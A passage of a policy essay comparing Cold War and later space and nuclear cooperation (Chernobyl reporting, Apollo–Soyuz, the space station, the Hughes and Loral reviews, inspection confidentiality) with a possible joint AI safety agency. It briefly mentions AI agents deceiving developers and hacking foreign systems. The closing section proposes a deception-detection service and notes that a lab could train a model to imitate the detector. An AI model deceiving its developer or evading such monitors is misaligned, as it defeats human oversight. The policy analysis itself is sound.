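Training simulators, which reproduce a reactor's control room, also need computers, but there is no known case of a Western government blocking one. American and Russian contractors later built simulators together, according to PNNL, an American government laboratory. There is also no sign that Western officials tried to withhold accident reports or operating advice from Soviet plants because Moscow might benefit more. The clearly documented relative-gains objections concerned equipment with military uses.

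### Why the exchange went ahead, and whether AI is similar

Hans Blix, who led the IAEA at the time, said that "a radiation cloud doesn't know international boundaries." That explains the notification convention well. But radiation could also cross borders in 1979, when the two governments stopped talking, so the danger was not enough to keep them talking without better political relations. The talks had already restarted before Chernobyl.

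AI accidents can cross borders even faster than fallout, since an agent with internet access can break into a foreign computer within seconds. But they may be harder to detect. Swedish instruments picked up Chernobyl without Moscow's help, whereas other countries have nothing to measure when an AI accident stays inside a laboratory. Governments would therefore depend more on each other to report accidents honestly.

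The low military value of the information probably mattered too. Knowing how Americans trained reactor operators would not help a Soviet engineer build a better missile, and Moscow already had thousands of warheads. In Grieco's terms, the gap in military gains was close to zero, as it had been for the idea of a coded lock. The American decisions fit this explanation, since the controls fell on computers and robots.

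This explanation is much weaker for AI, because a company can sell a model as a coding assistant while an army uses the same model to find flaws in enemy networks. A notice that an AI accident has happened is still about as harmless as a reactor report. Elicitation code is more like the mainframes, because whoever has it can easily put it to another use.

Operators also had a commercial reason to help each other. According to WANO's own history, Chernobyl made it clear that an event at one plant affected every plant. In a speech 30 years after WANO's founding, Mitchell said the industry's three big accidents had damaged its reputation, slowed its growth and raised its costs. A French utility had little to lose if a Soviet plant ran more safely, because the two hardly competed for customers.

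AI companies do compete across borders, so an American developer might gain users when a Chinese rival has a bad accident. A very serious accident could change that by leading governments to restrict the whole industry. Until then, companies have a weaker reason than the utilities had to help a foreign competitor.

The Soviet side also needed help because it had many reactors with known defects, and Western governments were willing to pay for part of the work. China's AI companies have no comparable need, so they would probably be less open in exchange for American safety knowledge.

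### Trusting a rival's report

The Vienna meeting shows that a report can be detailed and largely accurate but still seriously misleading. INSAG's experts found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop an alternative. They also had no evidence for judging the rules the operators had supposedly broken, and some of those rules turned out not to exist. If a Chinese or American laboratory blamed an accident on careless staff, the other side should therefore ask to see the instructions the staff had at the time.

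The rival also needs some raw data to check the explanation. Data on control rod positions helped expose the Soviet omission and revealed little of military value. The best evidence about an AI accident is often the agents' full transcripts, which are much more sensitive, so an AI accident report that is safe to send may be harder to check than the Soviet one was.

A country may fix a danger that it leaves out of its reports. Soviet engineers began modifying the other RBMKs, including their shutdown systems, soon after the accident, even though the delegation had not explained the rod problem in Vienna. A Chinese laboratory could likewise repair a flaw that it was too embarrassed to admit, but other laboratories would still have the same flaw because they hadn't been told about it.

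Distrust also does harm when the data are good. Mervis reported in *A Year Later, Chernobyl Research Still Under a Cloud* that, a year after the accident, doubts about Soviet data were already hampering research on how radiation affects people. INSAG did not correct its account until 1992, using reports by two Soviet committees that were much more critical of the reactor.

Soviet experts admitted the omitted rod problem in 1987, and the two governments still signed their agreement the next year. The notification convention already calls for states to respond promptly to an affected country's questions. For AI, a government's willingness to answer such questions and correct its first account would be better evidence of good faith than a polished report.

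## Technology-transfer objections to Apollo–Soyuz and to Russian roles in the space station

In July 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft carrying three astronauts docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz carrying two cosmonauts. For two days the crews visited each other and ran joint experiments. This was closer cooperation than that of reactor operators, who could exchange reports without connecting their plants.

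The official aim of Apollo–Soyuz was to test docking equipment that could one day let either country rescue the other's crews. The mission was also meant as a visible sign of détente, the easing of the Cold War in the early 1970s. But spaceflight technology was much closer to weapons technology than reactor safety was. The Space Review's *Handshakes and histories* points out that the organisations behind the Soviet space programme also developed long-range missiles.

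### What the engineers had to exchange

The existing docking gear on Apollo and Soyuz did not fit together. According to NASA, its engineer Caldwell Johnson proposed a mechanism with two matching halves, so that either ship could play the active role, and Vladimir Syromiatnikov showed a Soviet version in Moscow in late 1971. *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, illustrates the docking sequence. A guide ring on one ship met the ring on the other, and latches caught. The guide ring then pulled back to line up the ships, and stronger latches made an airtight joint.

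The difference between the ships' atmospheres was a harder problem. According to NASA fact sheets in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Apollo* file, Soyuz used nitrogen and oxygen at sea-level pressure, 760 millimetres of mercury, while Apollo used pure oxygen at about 260. Anyone who went straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked the bends, in which nitrogen forms bubbles in the body. NASA therefore built a docking module, a three-metre airlock between the ships. The Soviets agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz to about 520 during the visits, which spared the crews a long wait in the airlock. They also had to add fire precautions, because the air in Soyuz would contain a larger share of oxygen.

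The Soviets equipped Soyuz with a radio that worked on an American frequency and a device that let Apollo measure its distance from Soyuz. American technicians checked their radio equipment on Soyuz before launch. Each country sent representatives to the other's mission control, and the crews learned each other's language.

Agreeing on all this took a lot of time. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the mission, quotes the notes of an American who led a working group in July 1972. He complained that the group couldn't finish anything quickly and that "translations cannot be trusted".

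### How an interface document limited disclosure

The two countries agreed on one set of interface specifications for the docking system and each built its own half, so neither had to share a complete spacecraft design. Such specifications have to cover the shape of the parts that touch, the position of the latches and the forces at contact, but they can leave out nearly everything behind the docking ring. For example, the American half absorbed the shock of contact hydraulically, and the Soviet half electromechanically.

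Each side could also do much of its testing alone. In December 1974, the Soviets flew a rehearsal mission, Soyuz 16, with a ring that imitated the American half of the docking system. The crew opened and closed the latches, aligned the ring and tested an emergency release.

The engineers could therefore make progress while knowing fairly little about each other's spacecraft. In early 1974, nearly two years after the two governments approved the mission, NASA's team still did not fully understand how Soyuz was controlled, according to Ezell and Ezell. Soviet engineers explained it that June because the astronauts asked.

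To show that the mission was safe, each side needed to know about the other's past failures as well as the interface specification, because a fire or leak in one ship could kill both crews. The Soviets told NASA with unusual frankness why a Soyuz had lost its air in June 1971, killing three cosmonauts. NASA had sent Moscow its report on the Apollo 13 accident.

The Soviets were still careful about how much they explained. After Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a Soviet space station in August 1974, Konstantin Bushuyev, who led the Soviet side of the project, told his American counterpart, Glynn Lunney, that the trouble lay in an automatic docking system that the joint mission would not use. The written account added that all the systems relevant to the joint mission had worked. The Soviets thus gave NASA the main information it needed without fully describing the automatic system.

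Confidentiality caused a different problem before Soyuz 16. The Soviets offered to tell NASA the launch date five days ahead so that American stations could prepare to track the flight, but only if NASA kept the date secret until launch. Lunney replied that NASA would rather have no information than information it had to hide from the American press. The Soviets telephoned after the launch instead, and NASA tracked the spacecraft anyway. An AI agency could face the same problem if one member had to publish what another would share only in confidence.

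### What visitors were allowed to see

The Soviets also controlled who met the Americans. An order of December 1972 set up a new mission control centre at a secret institute near Moscow, according to The Space Review, which cites documents since released by the Russian space agency. The institute was to isolate its defence work and limit where Americans could go. Soviet organisations had to list the employees who would deal with the Americans, and those employees were taken off military projects for the duration of the joint work. The KGB, the Soviet security service, oversaw the arrangements.

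The Soviets even hid part of Bushuyev's job, presenting him as a professor from the Academy of Sciences when he was a senior designer at the bureau that built Soyuz. NASA could work with him without knowing this, but the information would have helped it judge how much he knew and whom he answered to.

American intelligence also gathered information from the exchange. After the mission, the Smithsonian museum in Washington displayed a full-size model of Soyuz. A group of intelligence officers visited one evening to measure it so that they could interpret their other information on Soviet spacecraft more accurately.

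### Who critics thought would gain

Apollo–Soyuz's best-known critic was William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin. He complained mostly about safety, but he also made a relative-gains argument. According to a CIA record of a June 1975 briefing, he thought the United States had little if anything to gain and that there was "more to be gained by the Soviets". Staff of a House committee had already asked the CIA what the United States would gain "technologically", a question that greatly concerned the committee's chairman, Olin Teague.

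Proxmire's argument holds even if k is low in Grieco's formula. If the American gain V is zero and the Soviet gain W is positive, U is −kW, and the United States should refuse even if it cares only slightly about its relative position. The disagreement was over V. Supporters valued the mission as a sign of peace and thought it had opened up the Soviet space programme. Critics called it a "costly space circus". NASA spent about $214 million on it and also used a leftover spacecraft and rocket worth $100 million.

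Some of the press agreed with the critics. Proxmire put into the Congressional Record a Washington Post article headlined "Apollo-Soyuz: Another Wheat Deal", a reference to the Soviet purchase of subsidised American grain in 1972, which many Americans felt had cheated them. Critics also said the flight helped Moscow present itself as America's technological equal. That is a relative gain in prestige, which guarding technical designs could not have prevented.

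On 14 July, the day before launch, Proxmire cited CIA data to argue that there had been "some technology flow" to the Soviet Union and that later joint missions could cause more. But according to Ezell and Ezell, he summarised the main Soviet advantage as the chance to watch how Americans managed a space programme. At the June briefing, a CIA official had expected neither side to gain much technically, because so much about Apollo was already public. He likewise thought the Soviets would benefit mainly from observation, in this case of more efficient American training.

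Management know-how could have been worth a lot to the Soviets. In a 1973 study, which The Black Vault has published, the CIA blamed the failures of the Soviet space programme first on technology but more fundamentally on management. But it thought this weakness was inherent in the Soviet system, in which case a few hundred engineers could hardly have fixed it by watching Americans work.

Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's Johnson Space Center, rejected the charge of a technological giveaway. In his foreword to Ezell and Ezell's official history, he argued that nobody can build an Apollo from a book or a factory visit, because it takes years of accumulated work and experienced people. He estimated that about a hundred Americans and no more than two hundred Soviets ever met their counterparts. Kraft was defending his own centre's project, and tacit knowledge of this kind does spread through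 such meetings. But he was probably right that they were too few and too narrow to pass on much of it.

Later reviews did not find serious harm. A 1980 report by the Congressional Research Service found no evidence that a technological giveaway had damaged either side. In 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that experts still disagreed. Some believed the Soviets had acquired valuable information on command and control and on managing complex systems, while others thought the Soviets had learned little that could hurt the United States. The reviews do not provide enough information to measure the transfer, but a large military benefit would probably have left clearer signs.

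The United States later benefited from Soviet work on the docking mechanism. The Soviet Union kept developing it after the United States had stopped, and in the 1990s NASA bought Russian-built versions for the Space Shuttle.

### Why no second mission followed

In May 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to study a joint flight of the Space Shuttle and a Soviet Salyut space station, possibly in 1981. The pairing made sense because the Shuttle could carry heavy equipment and Salyut could stay in orbit for a long time. In February 1978, NASA's *Summaries of Two US-Soviet Meetings Issued* (1978) still listed three more meetings for that year.

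The project then faded for mainly political reasons. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, written about two years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, attributes the sudden fall in cooperation to the invasion. The Office of Technology Assessment dates the trouble earlier. By 1978, disputes over human rights had strained relations, and the White House was asking whether the United States should be seen as Moscow's partner in another costly spectacle. The joint flight was thus in doubt before the invasion, which made a revival less likely. The general space agreement lapsed in 1982, when Washington was punishing Moscow for martial law in Poland.

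Fear of technology transfer had more influence on the work that continued. By February 1985, the Defense Department listed the expansion of the Soviet space programme as one of six major goals of Soviet weapons programmes. American scientists who had instruments on two Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet described a "maze" of agencies that had to review their plans. One of the instruments, a dust counter from the University of Chicago, flew as part of a German package. The scientists said their work carried little risk of technology transfer, and the agencies eventually approved all of it.

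That record of approvals may not show the full effect of fears about technology transfer, because scientists and agencies often dropped or trimmed proposals before anyone reviewed them. Many who had worked with the Soviets expected larger projects to meet "insurmountable" resistance, so these fears may have prevented some missions that were never submitted for review.

France, by comparison, worked with the Soviet space programme through the same political crises. It tried to control sensitive technology by briefing its scientists and packaging equipment so that the Soviets could not examine it. But it defined sensitive technology much more narrowly than the United States did, and restricted only technology with direct military uses. French planners thought that the scientific benefits and keeping a channel open were worth more than a symbolic protest. The United States could have made the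 same choice, though it had more advanced technology to lose.

### Why Russia joined the space station

The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) attributes the new joint programmes of the early 1990s to the broad political rapprochement after the Soviet Union collapsed, and says they would have been unimaginable a few years earlier.

The United States also needed help with its planned space station, which was over budget and had come within one vote of cancellation in the House of Representatives in June 1993. Russia had years of experience with its own station, Mir. The Clinton administration hoped that Russian participation would save time and money, and that paying Russian rocket engineers at home would discourage them from working for countries such as Iran. Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin agreed on a joint station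 in September 1993, and the United States and its partners formally invited Russia that December.

Before Russia joined the space station program, Washington wanted it to change a contract under which a Russian agency would supply India with rocket engines and the technology to make them. The United States considered the deal a breach of international guidelines on missile exports and imposed sanctions on both parties to the contract in 1992. In July 1993, Russia agreed to sell finished engines without the production technology and to follow the guidelines. NASA then agreed to pay Russia $400 million over four years for work on Mir and the new station. American officials used space cooperation here to stop technology from spreading, which is almost the reverse of the objection that Apollo–Soyuz would spread it.

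Russia built some of the station's most important parts. A Russian company made the first module, Zarya, which NASA paid for and owns. Russia also supplied Zvezda, with living quarters, life support and engines, as well as cargo ships and the Soyuz craft that served as lifeboats. The main delay on the Russian side was Zvezda, which reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late. It was late mainly because the Russian government had not paid its builders on time, rather than because of American secrecy. NASA paid for a backup propulsion module in case Zvezda never arrived.

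### Licences for meetings and limits on payments

The station's engineers used interface documents, as the Apollo–Soyuz engineers had, but the station also had legal rules for sharing data beyond those documents. Under their 1998 agreement, the partners could normally share data about interfaces, integration and safety without special restrictions. They could mark detailed design and manufacturing data as sensitive and limit its use, and no partner had to make a transfer that broke its own laws.

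American companies often needed a State Department approval, called a technical assistance agreement, before their engineers could help Russian colleagues with controlled technology. The agreement specified who could take part and what they could discuss. An engineer could explain how two modules connected, but might have to stop when a Russian colleague asked why a part had failed and how to redesign it. These limits made meetings slower and more awkward, especially when a fault lay deep inside one side's equipment, but they did not stop the partners from building the station.

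The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 was a more serious obstacle. It barred the US government from making extra payments for the station to the Russian space agency and bodies under its control, unless the president determined that Russia was working to keep weapons and missile technology from Iran. Congress worried about what Iran might gain from Russia, so the law was not mainly a relative-gains objection to helping Russia.

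The law limiting payments to Russia did little harm at first because an earlier deal obliged Russia to provide some flights without further payment. That deal was running out when the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, which left Soyuz as the only way to carry crews to the station for more than two years. Because the United States needed Russian flights, Congress amended the law in 2005 so that NASA could buy seats, and it later extended the permission several times. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA relied on Soyuz to launch its astronauts until 2020, and the price of a seat rose from roughly $20 million to more than $80 million.

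### Dependence after 2014 and 2022

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline to send up their astronauts, who then could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft. His taunt gave the United States a good reason to end that dependence. SpaceX began carrying astronauts for NASA in 2020.

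Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained the partnership further. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, hinted that the station could fall out of orbit without Russian help. But the Russian section relied on American electricity, and neither side could easily run the station alone. In July 2022, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, so that each would have someone aboard if the other's spacecraft were grounded. The European Space Agency had suspended its joint Mars rover mission with Russia within weeks of the invasion, but that mission could be postponed more easily than work on a station where people were already living.

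The arrangement has lasted despite continuing suspicion about technology transfer. In December 2025, Russia replaced the cosmonaut Oleg Artemyev on an upcoming SpaceX flight. The news site The Insider reported that he had photographed SpaceX documents and engines in breach of American export rules. Russia's space agency said only that he had moved to another job. The exchange continued despite the allegation, with another cosmonaut taking his seat.

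Russia has committed to the station until 2028, and NASA plans to retire it around 2030. NASA has reduced its dependence on Russia by using American cargo ships to raise the station's orbit and hiring SpaceX to build the craft that will bring it down. There is no similar joint project to follow, and Astronomy's *50 years since the ‘Handshake in Space’* calls the future of the partnership "decidedly murky".

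### What the fear of helping Moscow changed

Fears of relative gains mostly affected how this cooperation was carried out, including whom engineers could meet, what they could explain and how long approvals took. They may also have kept larger projects from being considered in the early 1980s. But the clear breaks came after political disputes, such as those over human rights, Afghanistan and Poland, and none followed the discovery that a joint mission had leaked something important. Political disputes and fears of relative gains are partly linked, since officials worry more about a rival's gains when relations are bad.

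The interface documents are the most useful precedent for AI. Engineers can check that a docking ring fits without knowing how the rest of the ship works. Two AI laboratories could similarly agree on a format for test results or accident notices and keep their models private. The precedent does not extend to elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do, because testers need access to more than the interface.

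The station's other source of stability would be harder to copy. Its partners kept working together because each needed the other to keep the crew safe. American and Chinese AI laboratories can run their models without each other, so either country could leave a joint agency much more easily, even if the agency was useful to both.

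## Launch-failure reviews and the exclusion of China from US space work

In the 1990s, American engineers helped China improve its rockets while investigating why three of them had failed. This is the closest historical case to what sceptics of a joint AI agency fear, which is that safety work will improve a rival's technology.

American companies were using Chinese rockets because American ones were scarce and expensive. The United States had cut back production because it expected the Space Shuttle to replace them, and an American launch cost two to four times as much as a Chinese or Russian one. Between December 1992 and February 1996, three Chinese Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. The House committee under Christopher Cox, whose report helped end the exchanges between nuclear laboratories, began by investigating the reviews of these failures.

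### Hughes and the nose cone

Hughes, a California satellite maker, lost satellites in December 1992 and January 1995. It blamed the fairing, the shell at the top of the rocket that protects the satellite. In strong winter winds, the fairing came apart along its joints and collapsed, crushing the satellite's fuel tanks.

China at first took only part of this advice. It added rivets to the fairing but did not make the structural changes Hughes had suggested, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). The 1995 rocket then failed in the same way.

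The second review lasted about five months and was much more detailed. Hughes engineers worked with Chinese engineers in Beijing on coupled loads analysis, which calculates how a rocket and its satellite shake each other in flight. The Hughes engineers found the Chinese calculations deficient. One Hughes engineer described the work to a CIA analyst, who recalled it as "a free-flow exchange", according to the Cox Report's chapter on Hughes.

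The two sides never publicly agreed on the cause. Their joint statement listed both the fairing and the connection between satellite and rocket as possible causes. But China strengthened the fairing, improved its loads analysis and set stricter wind limits, and the rocket's next two launches succeeded.

A Commerce Department official cleared Hughes to hand over its findings in 1995, wrongly assuming that the fairing was part of the satellite. Because the fairing is part of the rocket, the State Department should have made the decision, and the official later acknowledged his mistake. No government monitor oversaw the exchange.

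### The Loral committee's three possible faults

On 15 February 1996, a new rocket model, the Long March 3B, crashed into a hillside 22 seconds after lift-off. It was carrying a satellite built by Loral, another American company. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates are as high as about 100.

Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the device that measures the rocket's orientation. Insurers had already paid out almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures and would not cover another launch without an independent review. China therefore invited a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to chair a committee of American and European experts.

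The committee noticed that a broken wire in the inner frame did not explain all the data the rocket had sent back. It suggested two other places to look, including the follow-up frame, and recommended testing all three possibilities. During the meetings, Chinese engineers had rejected the follow-up frame as the cause. According to the Cox Report's chapter on Loral, they began testing that frame about 20 May, ten days after they received the committee's report. They found the fault there, in the wiring joints of an amplifier.

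By April 1997, China had announced 44 corrective measures, which covered all the committee's recommendations. Loral denied that any of the improvements resulted from its participation. Given the dates, it is hard to believe that Loral didn't help diagnose the fault, although Chinese engineers might eventually have found it themselves.

Loral knew it had no licence for this work. A Defense Department analyst learned of the review from a trade newspaper. Loral's export-control staff had told the committee that members could ask questions, accept or reject Chinese conclusions and discuss public information. The State Department took a stricter view of the munitions rules, under which an expert who uses only public information can still provide a controlled "defense service" by steering a discussion towards the right answer. An AI evaluator could similarly steer a foreign laboratory by telling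 it which of a hundred published methods to try.

### How much the advice helped China's missiles

Satellite launchers and long-range missiles both need reliable guidance and a structure that survives the flight. Chinese engineers could also carry lessons between the two programmes. The deputy director of a Beijing institute for control devices attended both rounds of the Loral meetings, and the Cox committee thought he could have passed what he learned to missile engineers.

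The specific repairs probably mattered less than the method used to diagnose the failures. China's deployed missiles had no fairings. A team from several US agencies considered the Long March 3B's guidance system an unlikely choice for future intercontinental missiles, though the Cox committee thought China could adapt it. The team worried most that China had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, because China could use the same process on any missile that failed a test.

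American officials disagreed about the size of the benefit.

| Assessment | Review | Benefit to China |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, June 1996 | Loral | No significant missile know-how |
| Defense Department, August 1996 | Loral | Potential for moderate harm to US security |
| State Department, March 1997 | Loral | Could make the guidance system significantly more reliable |
| Defense Department, May 1997 | Loral | Likely to make rockets and missiles more reliable |
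| Interagency team, July 1998 | Loral | May have found the fault sooner and learned better methods |
| Defense Department, December 1998 | Hughes | More reliable rockets; for missiles, mainly a better fairing |
| State Department, December 1998 | Hughes | Significant help to the space programme; harm to US security hard to quantify |

The agencies disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The CIA considered only proliferation and reviewed only the committee's preliminary report, while the State Department's 1997 assessment was about the rocket's guidance system. The State Department also thought Hughes had given more detailed help than Loral, even though the Loral case is better known.

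The Cox committee concluded that the information would be useful for the design and reliability of future Chinese missiles. The Stanford assessment questioned the committee's findings at length in 1999. In its chapter on rockets, Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert on Chinese missiles, argued that the committee had presumed the worst, and that China would probably choose simpler missile designs that didn't need Hughes's sophisticated analysis. Cox was therefore wrong when he wrote in 2001 that nobody except the companies had ever seriously questioned the findings (Cox, in *Satellite Exports*).

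But the Stanford assessment accepted that the example of rigorous fault analysis and quality control might help China design future rockets and missiles. The critics and the interagency team therefore agreed about what had leaked, and their main disagreement was over how much it would help China.

China disputed the American account too. In a July 1999 rebuttal, republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999), it explained that coupled loads analysis uses a simplified model from which nobody can reconstruct the real satellite. This reasonably answers the fear that China had learned satellite secrets, but not the Defense Department's concern that Chinese engineers had learned to do the analysis better.

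### Penalties and the new satellite controls

The Justice Department investigated both companies but did not bring criminal charges. The State Department pursued civil penalties. Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, including $6 million to improve its compliance with export rules. In March 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 charges for $32 million. These penalties were for breaking export rules, so their size is weak evidence of how much China's missiles improved.

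Congress had already tightened export controls on the whole industry. The Clinton administration had moved the licensing of commercial satellites to the Commerce Department in 1996, but an October 1998 law returned it to the State Department and put the satellites on the munitions list. From 1999, a company exporting a television satellite needed the same kind of licence as one exporting weapons.

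Johnston and colleagues reported that, early on, the State Department could not process applications predictably and some foreign customers no longer wanted to buy American satellites. The rules treated allies much like other countries. Universities that built research satellites had to register as munitions contractors and get a security plan approved before they could hold even preliminary scientific discussions with foreigners.

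The long-term cost is harder to measure. Industry groups often said that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, but that period starts four years before the new controls and includes the collapse of the telecoms boom and stronger European competition. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, companies estimated that they had lost a total of roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales to the controls between 2009 and 2012, though companies that wanted looser rules had an incentive to estimate high.

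The evidence that the controls encouraged foreign competitors is better. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. China could still sell launches to some foreign customers, and American suppliers lost business.

Congress allowed a partial reversal in January 2013, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites and their parts returned to Commerce Department control, which made them easier to sell to allies. The law still prohibited exporting them to China or launching them there, so the restriction at issue in the Hughes and Loral cases remained.

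### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

In April 2011, Congress also barred NASA from using its money to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies, or to host official Chinese visitors at its facilities, without specific congressional permission. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, added the ban to the agency's funding law, and Congress has renewed it ever since.

NASA can get an exception to the ban by certifying to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of transferring technology or information with security or economic implications. It must also certify that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials the United States has found directly involved in human rights violations. The ban does not cover multilateral work, so American and Chinese scientists can take part in the same international conference.

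NASA has sometimes applied the ban too broadly. In 2013, it turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets at one of its research centres. Wolf objected that his amendment covered only bilateral meetings, and NASA let the scientists apply again.

Some useful contacts have continued. In early 2021, the two space agencies exchanged orbital data for their Mars spacecraft to avoid a collision. In October 2025, a NASA official said that China had for the first time warned NASA that two satellites might collide and offered to move its own. NASA had been sending China such warnings for years. A collision warning needs only a satellite's position and planned movement, so it reveals almost nothing about how to build one.

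In 2023, NASA gave Congress the certification required for NASA-funded researchers to apply to study Moon rocks from China's Chang'e-5 mission. In April 2025, China approved loans to seven foreign institutions, including Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States. In this case the United States was asking for something only China could provide, because the Chang'e-5 rocks are much younger than those the Apollo astronauts brought back.

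In 2026, some American politicians wanted tighter restrictions. Two senior Republicans asked NASA and the FBI about a 2024 paper that acknowledged NASA funding but had only Stanford and Chinese authors, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research*. The Washington Examiner editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) called for strict enforcement of the amendment. A Senate committee approved a bill with its own ban on NASA's cooperation with China (Jalopnik's *Senate Lays Out Its Biggest Plans For NASA In Years*).

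The White House budget office has proposed extending a similar ban to all federally funded research, starting in December. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that about 88% of a sample of 50,000 public comments were negative. Commenters are not a representative group, but many of the critics were scientists whose work the rule would affect. Without an exception for safety, the rule could stop federally funded AI researchers from working with Chinese colleagues.

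### China's programme after exclusion

China has done well without NASA. Since 2021, it has built its own space station, Tiangong, and become the only country to bring back samples from the far side of the Moon, as WTOP News' *Una nueva carrera espacial se desarrolla en el polo sur* (2026) reports. It also plans a permanent lunar base by 2040.

The Wolf Amendment can't have started China's space station project. China approved a plan leading to a station in 1992 and launched its first small orbital laboratory in September 2011, five months after Congress passed the amendment, so its engineers must have started building the laboratory long before. Space Daily's popular account, *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026), gives the amendment too much credit when it claims in its full title that China was excluded after 2011, "so it built its own". Exclusion may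 still have strengthened China's determination, and the United States had kept it out of the International Space Station before 2011 too.

### Do accident reviews leak, and does exclusion work?

The Hughes and Loral cases are good evidence that a joint accident review can improve a rival's technology. The Chinese side changed its diagnosis soon after the Loral committee's report and fixed the fairing after Hughes had identified its weaknesses. From late 1996, Long March rockets flew for more than a decade without a failed launch. China was also tightening its own quality control in those years, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the American advice.

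Nobody has publicly shown that the reviews made any Chinese missile more reliable. Doing so would require comparing missile tests from before and after the reviews and identifying changes that came from American advice, but China keeps most of that information secret. The lack of public proof is therefore only weak evidence that the missiles did not benefit, though it does not justify assuming that they did.

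China's achievements in space don't establish the opposite lesson either, that exclusion is pointless. Exclusion did not stop China's space programme, but it may have slowed it. Tiangong might have been ready sooner if NASA's engineers had spent ten years solving problems with Chinese colleagues. Supporters of the Wolf Amendment could also reply that its purpose was to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, and a Chinese Moon landing does not show whether it did.

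Supporters of exclusion have not shown how much technology it protected, and critics have not shown how much cooperation would have helped the United States. The Hughes and Loral reviews clearly benefited the United States, because safer Chinese rockets protected American-built satellites and their insurers. Most of that benefit disappeared after American satellites stopped flying on those rockets.

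In the accident reviews, experts helped China most when they criticised Chinese explanations and proposed tests. China could have learned that a rocket had crashed, or that its fairing had broken, without learning how to calculate the loads on the next one. A joint AI investigation would carry the same risk if American engineers helped a Chinese laboratory work out why its agents kept failing, even if both sides called the work safety research. Sharing a sanitised report of an American accident would carry much less risk, so the reviews support a narrower fear about AI than sceptics often express.

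## Rules an agency could use to limit what each member learns

An AI agency would need rules to stop its staff from drifting into the kind of diagnostic help that Hughes and Loral gave China. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked under such rules for decades, with some failures.

### How inspectors keep members' secrets

The IAEA has to learn a lot about a country's nuclear plants to check that no material is missing. Its agreement with Britain (UK government, 2018) repeats its duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". A state can keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may study them but not take them away. Many states have also accepted wider inspections with managed access, which lets them cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes, as long as the inspectors can still make their checks.

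American law adds a firmer limit. A nuclear company may give IAEA inspectors classified documents they need for verification, but only with specific permission from the NRC. That permission never covers Restricted Data, the legal category that includes weapon design.

A state may also refuse a particular inspector. This helps it keep out suspected spies, but it can also be used to keep out skilled inspectors. In September 2023, Iran rejected about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there. The IAEA condemned the decision but could not reverse it.

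The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects ordinary chemical factories as well as weapons sites, so it sees many trade secrets. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and each job description specifies what that employee may see. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but their duty not to disclose what they learned has no end date.

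The OPCW (2006) classifies confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how much damage a disclosure could do and how much "selective advantage" it could give a person, company or state. The second criterion is very close to a relative-gains test.

Chemical weapons inspectors must not record secrets unrelated to those weapons. The OPCW (2019) lists procedures for this, including cleaning equipment, changing clothes and, as a last resort, leaving equipment behind, because even dust on clothing can reveal what a factory makes. An AI evaluator could similarly leave her phone outside and her laptop with the developer.

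Some evidence suggests that such rules encourage states to share. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, argue that international bodies with effective confidentiality systems can get states to share sensitive information they would otherwise withhold. But much of this information is intelligence about other countries' violations, and a state that is glad to report a neighbour's secret reactor may still not want to explain its own technology.

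### Sharing a service but not the technology

An agency can also limit leaks by letting members use a technology without giving them the means to build it. INTELSAT, an international organisation founded in 1964, did this with communications satellites. Members shared the satellites and owned their own ground stations, and American and British engineers taught them in great detail how to run the stations. By 1979, even the Soviet Union, which was not a member, had an INTELSAT ground station.

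The United States kept much tighter control of rockets because they were too similar to missiles. INTELSAT launched all its satellites from Florida until 1983. The line between harmless and military technology was still disputed. In 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to selling China ground-station equipment because it would improve Chinese military communications. INTELSAT's permanent agreement barred specialised services for military purposes, but armed forces could still use INTELSAT's ordinary public circuits.

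American control of launches also encouraged a competitor. When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their own communications satellite, the United States insisted that it not compete commercially with INTELSAT. The two countries accepted this condition, but the experience strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which launched an INTELSAT satellite in 1983.

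An AI agency could similarly run a detection service. A laboratory would send in records of what its agents had done and get back a warning if the agents seemed to be deceiving their developer. The laboratory would not see the detector, which would protect the detector's design, but it would have to show the agency its records, which are some of its most sensitive material. If it sent enough records, it could also use the results to train a model that imitates the detector. The comparison with INTELSAT is weakest on bargaining power, because few countries could build a satellite network in 1964, while China already has strong AI laboratories.

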